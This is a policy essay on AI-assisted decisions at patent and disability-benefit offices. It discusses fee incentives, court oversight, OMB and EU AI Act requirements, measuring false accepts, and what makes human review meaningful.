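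Frakes and Wasserman propose raising examination fees to cover the full cost of examination and abolishing issuance fees. They would keep renewal fees, which encourage owners to give up patents they no longer value, but put the money in a separate fund that pays rebates to small applicants. They would also limit applicants to one repeat filing, since changing the fees wouldn't remove the incentive to clear the backlog by granting patents.

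Higher fees could discourage some good applications. The Hamilton Project replies that the US office charged less for examination than the other two major patent offices, and cites evidence that doubling or tripling the fee wouldn't substantially reduce access. Small inventors would still have to rely on a rebate instead of a guaranteed discount.

AI could weaken the financial incentive by making examination cheaper. If the cost fell below the examination fee, the office would no longer need fees from granted patents to cover it. But an office still short of money could increase grants much faster with AI, by changing a model's threshold. In Medicare's pilot, the contractors instead gain from refusals. In both cases, the people who set the threshold should not work for an organisation, or a part of one, whose income depends on the result.

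### Courts that look for patterns

Applicants can also hold an office to account in court. Gelbach and Marcus largely accept the criticism that federal courts don't do enough good to justify their cost when they correct individual agency decisions and set precedents. They defend the courts instead for "problem-oriented oversight", in which a judge who sees many appeals from one agency notices a recurring fault and presses the agency to fix its cause. The fault might be a biased immigration judge the agency hasn't dealt with, or a Social Security guidance document that distorts refusals across the country.

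This could work well for AI, because one repair to a model can correct thousands of later decisions, but the courts have to notice the fault first. In 2013, claimants appealed 18,779 decisions by Social Security judges to federal district courts. That was about 3 percent of all the judges' decisions, or about 6 percent of refusals if half of the decisions were refusals. At that rate, a flaw that wrongly refused 1,000 people would lead to about 60 lawsuits. If these were spread evenly across the 94 federal district courts, most courts would see one or none. Gelbach and Marcus propose that courts analyse data from appeals systematically, which would matter even more for a fault whose cases are so scattered.

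A flaw that wrongly approved 1,000 disability claims would produce no lawsuits. Gelbach and Marcus count it as an advantage that "aggrieved parties" bring problems to the courts, because the courts then learn of them with little effort. But this also means that courts hear about wrongful denials and not wrongful approvals, so an office that repaired its model only in response to court orders would not fix the flaws that cause wrongful approvals.

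### US rules for high-impact AI

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the main rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Its *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) applies the strictest requirements to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to important services. OMB presumes AI is high-impact if it decides requests for critical federal benefits, which should include disability claims. The list of presumed uses doesn't mention patents, so the Patent Office would have to apply the general definition.

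An agency that uses high-impact AI must:

- test it before use, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes;
- assess its likely effects, and have someone in the agency who didn't help to develop it review the assessment;
- get a signature from the person who accepts the risk;
- monitor the system, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight;
- offer affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal "any negative impacts", where appropriate.

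The signature matters most for accountability because it attaches a name to the office's decision to use the system. An official who signs individual rulings has no say in that decision.

Agencies can avoid some of these duties. Small, temporary pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB and normally publish a summary. An agency can also conclude that the AI isn't a principal basis for its decisions. Even with a human in charge, the AI's draft is a principal basis if officials sign it without reading, though it hardly is if they examine each case themselves. An office can't know which is happening until it measures how often officials catch bad drafts.

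Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy had reclassified some systems as not high-impact. These included general office assistants, which may have been reasonable to reclassify. The Commerce Department, which includes the Patent Office, and the health department, which runs Medicare, had not published updated inventories.

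Some agencies have since loosened their approach. In August, the government's personnel office said that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports that a new Homeland Security policy lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in it, even a ban on a particular use. Applicants can't use the OMB memo to challenge such choices, because it creates no rights for the public.

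### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI systems. Its list of high-risk uses, as adopted in 2024, includes deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits but doesn't mention patents. *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Deployers must also monitor the system, and suspend it and notify the supplier and regulators if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk. According to the German engineering association VDE, deployers must tell people when they use such a system to help make decisions about them, and public bodies must assess its effects on fundamental rights.

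The Act also requires deployers to keep the system's logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be far too short for a programme with appeals as slow as those for US disability benefits, so a benefits office has good reason to keep its logs longer.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The new date would apply to a system that decides benefit claims. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

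Neither the OMB memo's minimum practices nor these European duties specifically require an office to measure false accepts. OMB lets each agency choose its own measures. In a separate memo, OMB tells agencies to obtain suppliers' benchmark scores for accuracy and bias, according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. The European law requires the instructions for a high-risk system to declare its accuracy and "the relevant accuracy metrics", as quoted in myctrl.tools' *Article 15.3*. The provision doesn't name false accepts, though a regulator could decide that they are relevant.

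Regulators could require offices to report the rates of false accepts and false rejects separately. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute, because a model that makes only false accepts can score the same as one that makes only false rejects. OMB's requirement for appeals won't reveal the difference either.

### Whether a person should have to review every decision

Both sets of rules rely on human oversight, which is often less meaningful than it sounds. An official under a quota may sign drafts she hasn't checked, and officials who often overrule a system, as the Dutch assessors did, may do so unevenly. Stanford RegLab (2023), a research group that works with government agencies, warned that people may rely on AI too much, ignore it or veto it. It argued that agencies must test the system with its users in real conditions to learn which happens.

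RegLab sent a letter commenting on the draft of an earlier OMB memo, which the current one has replaced. Its main concern was that too much review could overwhelm benefit programmes. It said that special "AI appeals" could "bring a system to its knees", especially if they duplicated existing appeals. As an extreme example, it noted that the postal service can't let everyone opt out of the software that reads handwritten digits on envelopes. If a separate right of appeal sent one in ten of the 629,337 disability cases from 2013 back for a second hearing, Social Security would need about 117 more judges to hear them at the usual pace.

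Delay also hurts people who deserve benefits. States paid 97 percent of unemployment claims on time before the pandemic, but fewer than 60 percent once claims surged. RegLab adds that 44 percent of human decisions on food assistance already contain errors. That comparison is weak because the official measure covers refusals and terminations and counts procedural mistakes as well as wrong outcomes. The error rate also doesn't show that an AI examiner would do better.

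The current OMB memo lets agencies adapt their existing appeals to cover AI, which partly addresses RegLab's objection. This makes sense for disability claims, where a refused applicant can already get a hearing before a judge. But the judge should review the evidence before seeing the model's reasoning, as in a blind audit.

A rule that specifies what a review must include is therefore more useful than one that requires a person to look at every case. A reviewer needs enough time to read the evidence, the power to change the result and no penalty for using it. If an office can't provide these conditions for every file, it should provide them for contested decisions and a random sample of the rest, including approvals. It should also stop describing the remaining decisions as human-reviewed, so that responsibility for them stays with the people who chose the model and set its threshold.
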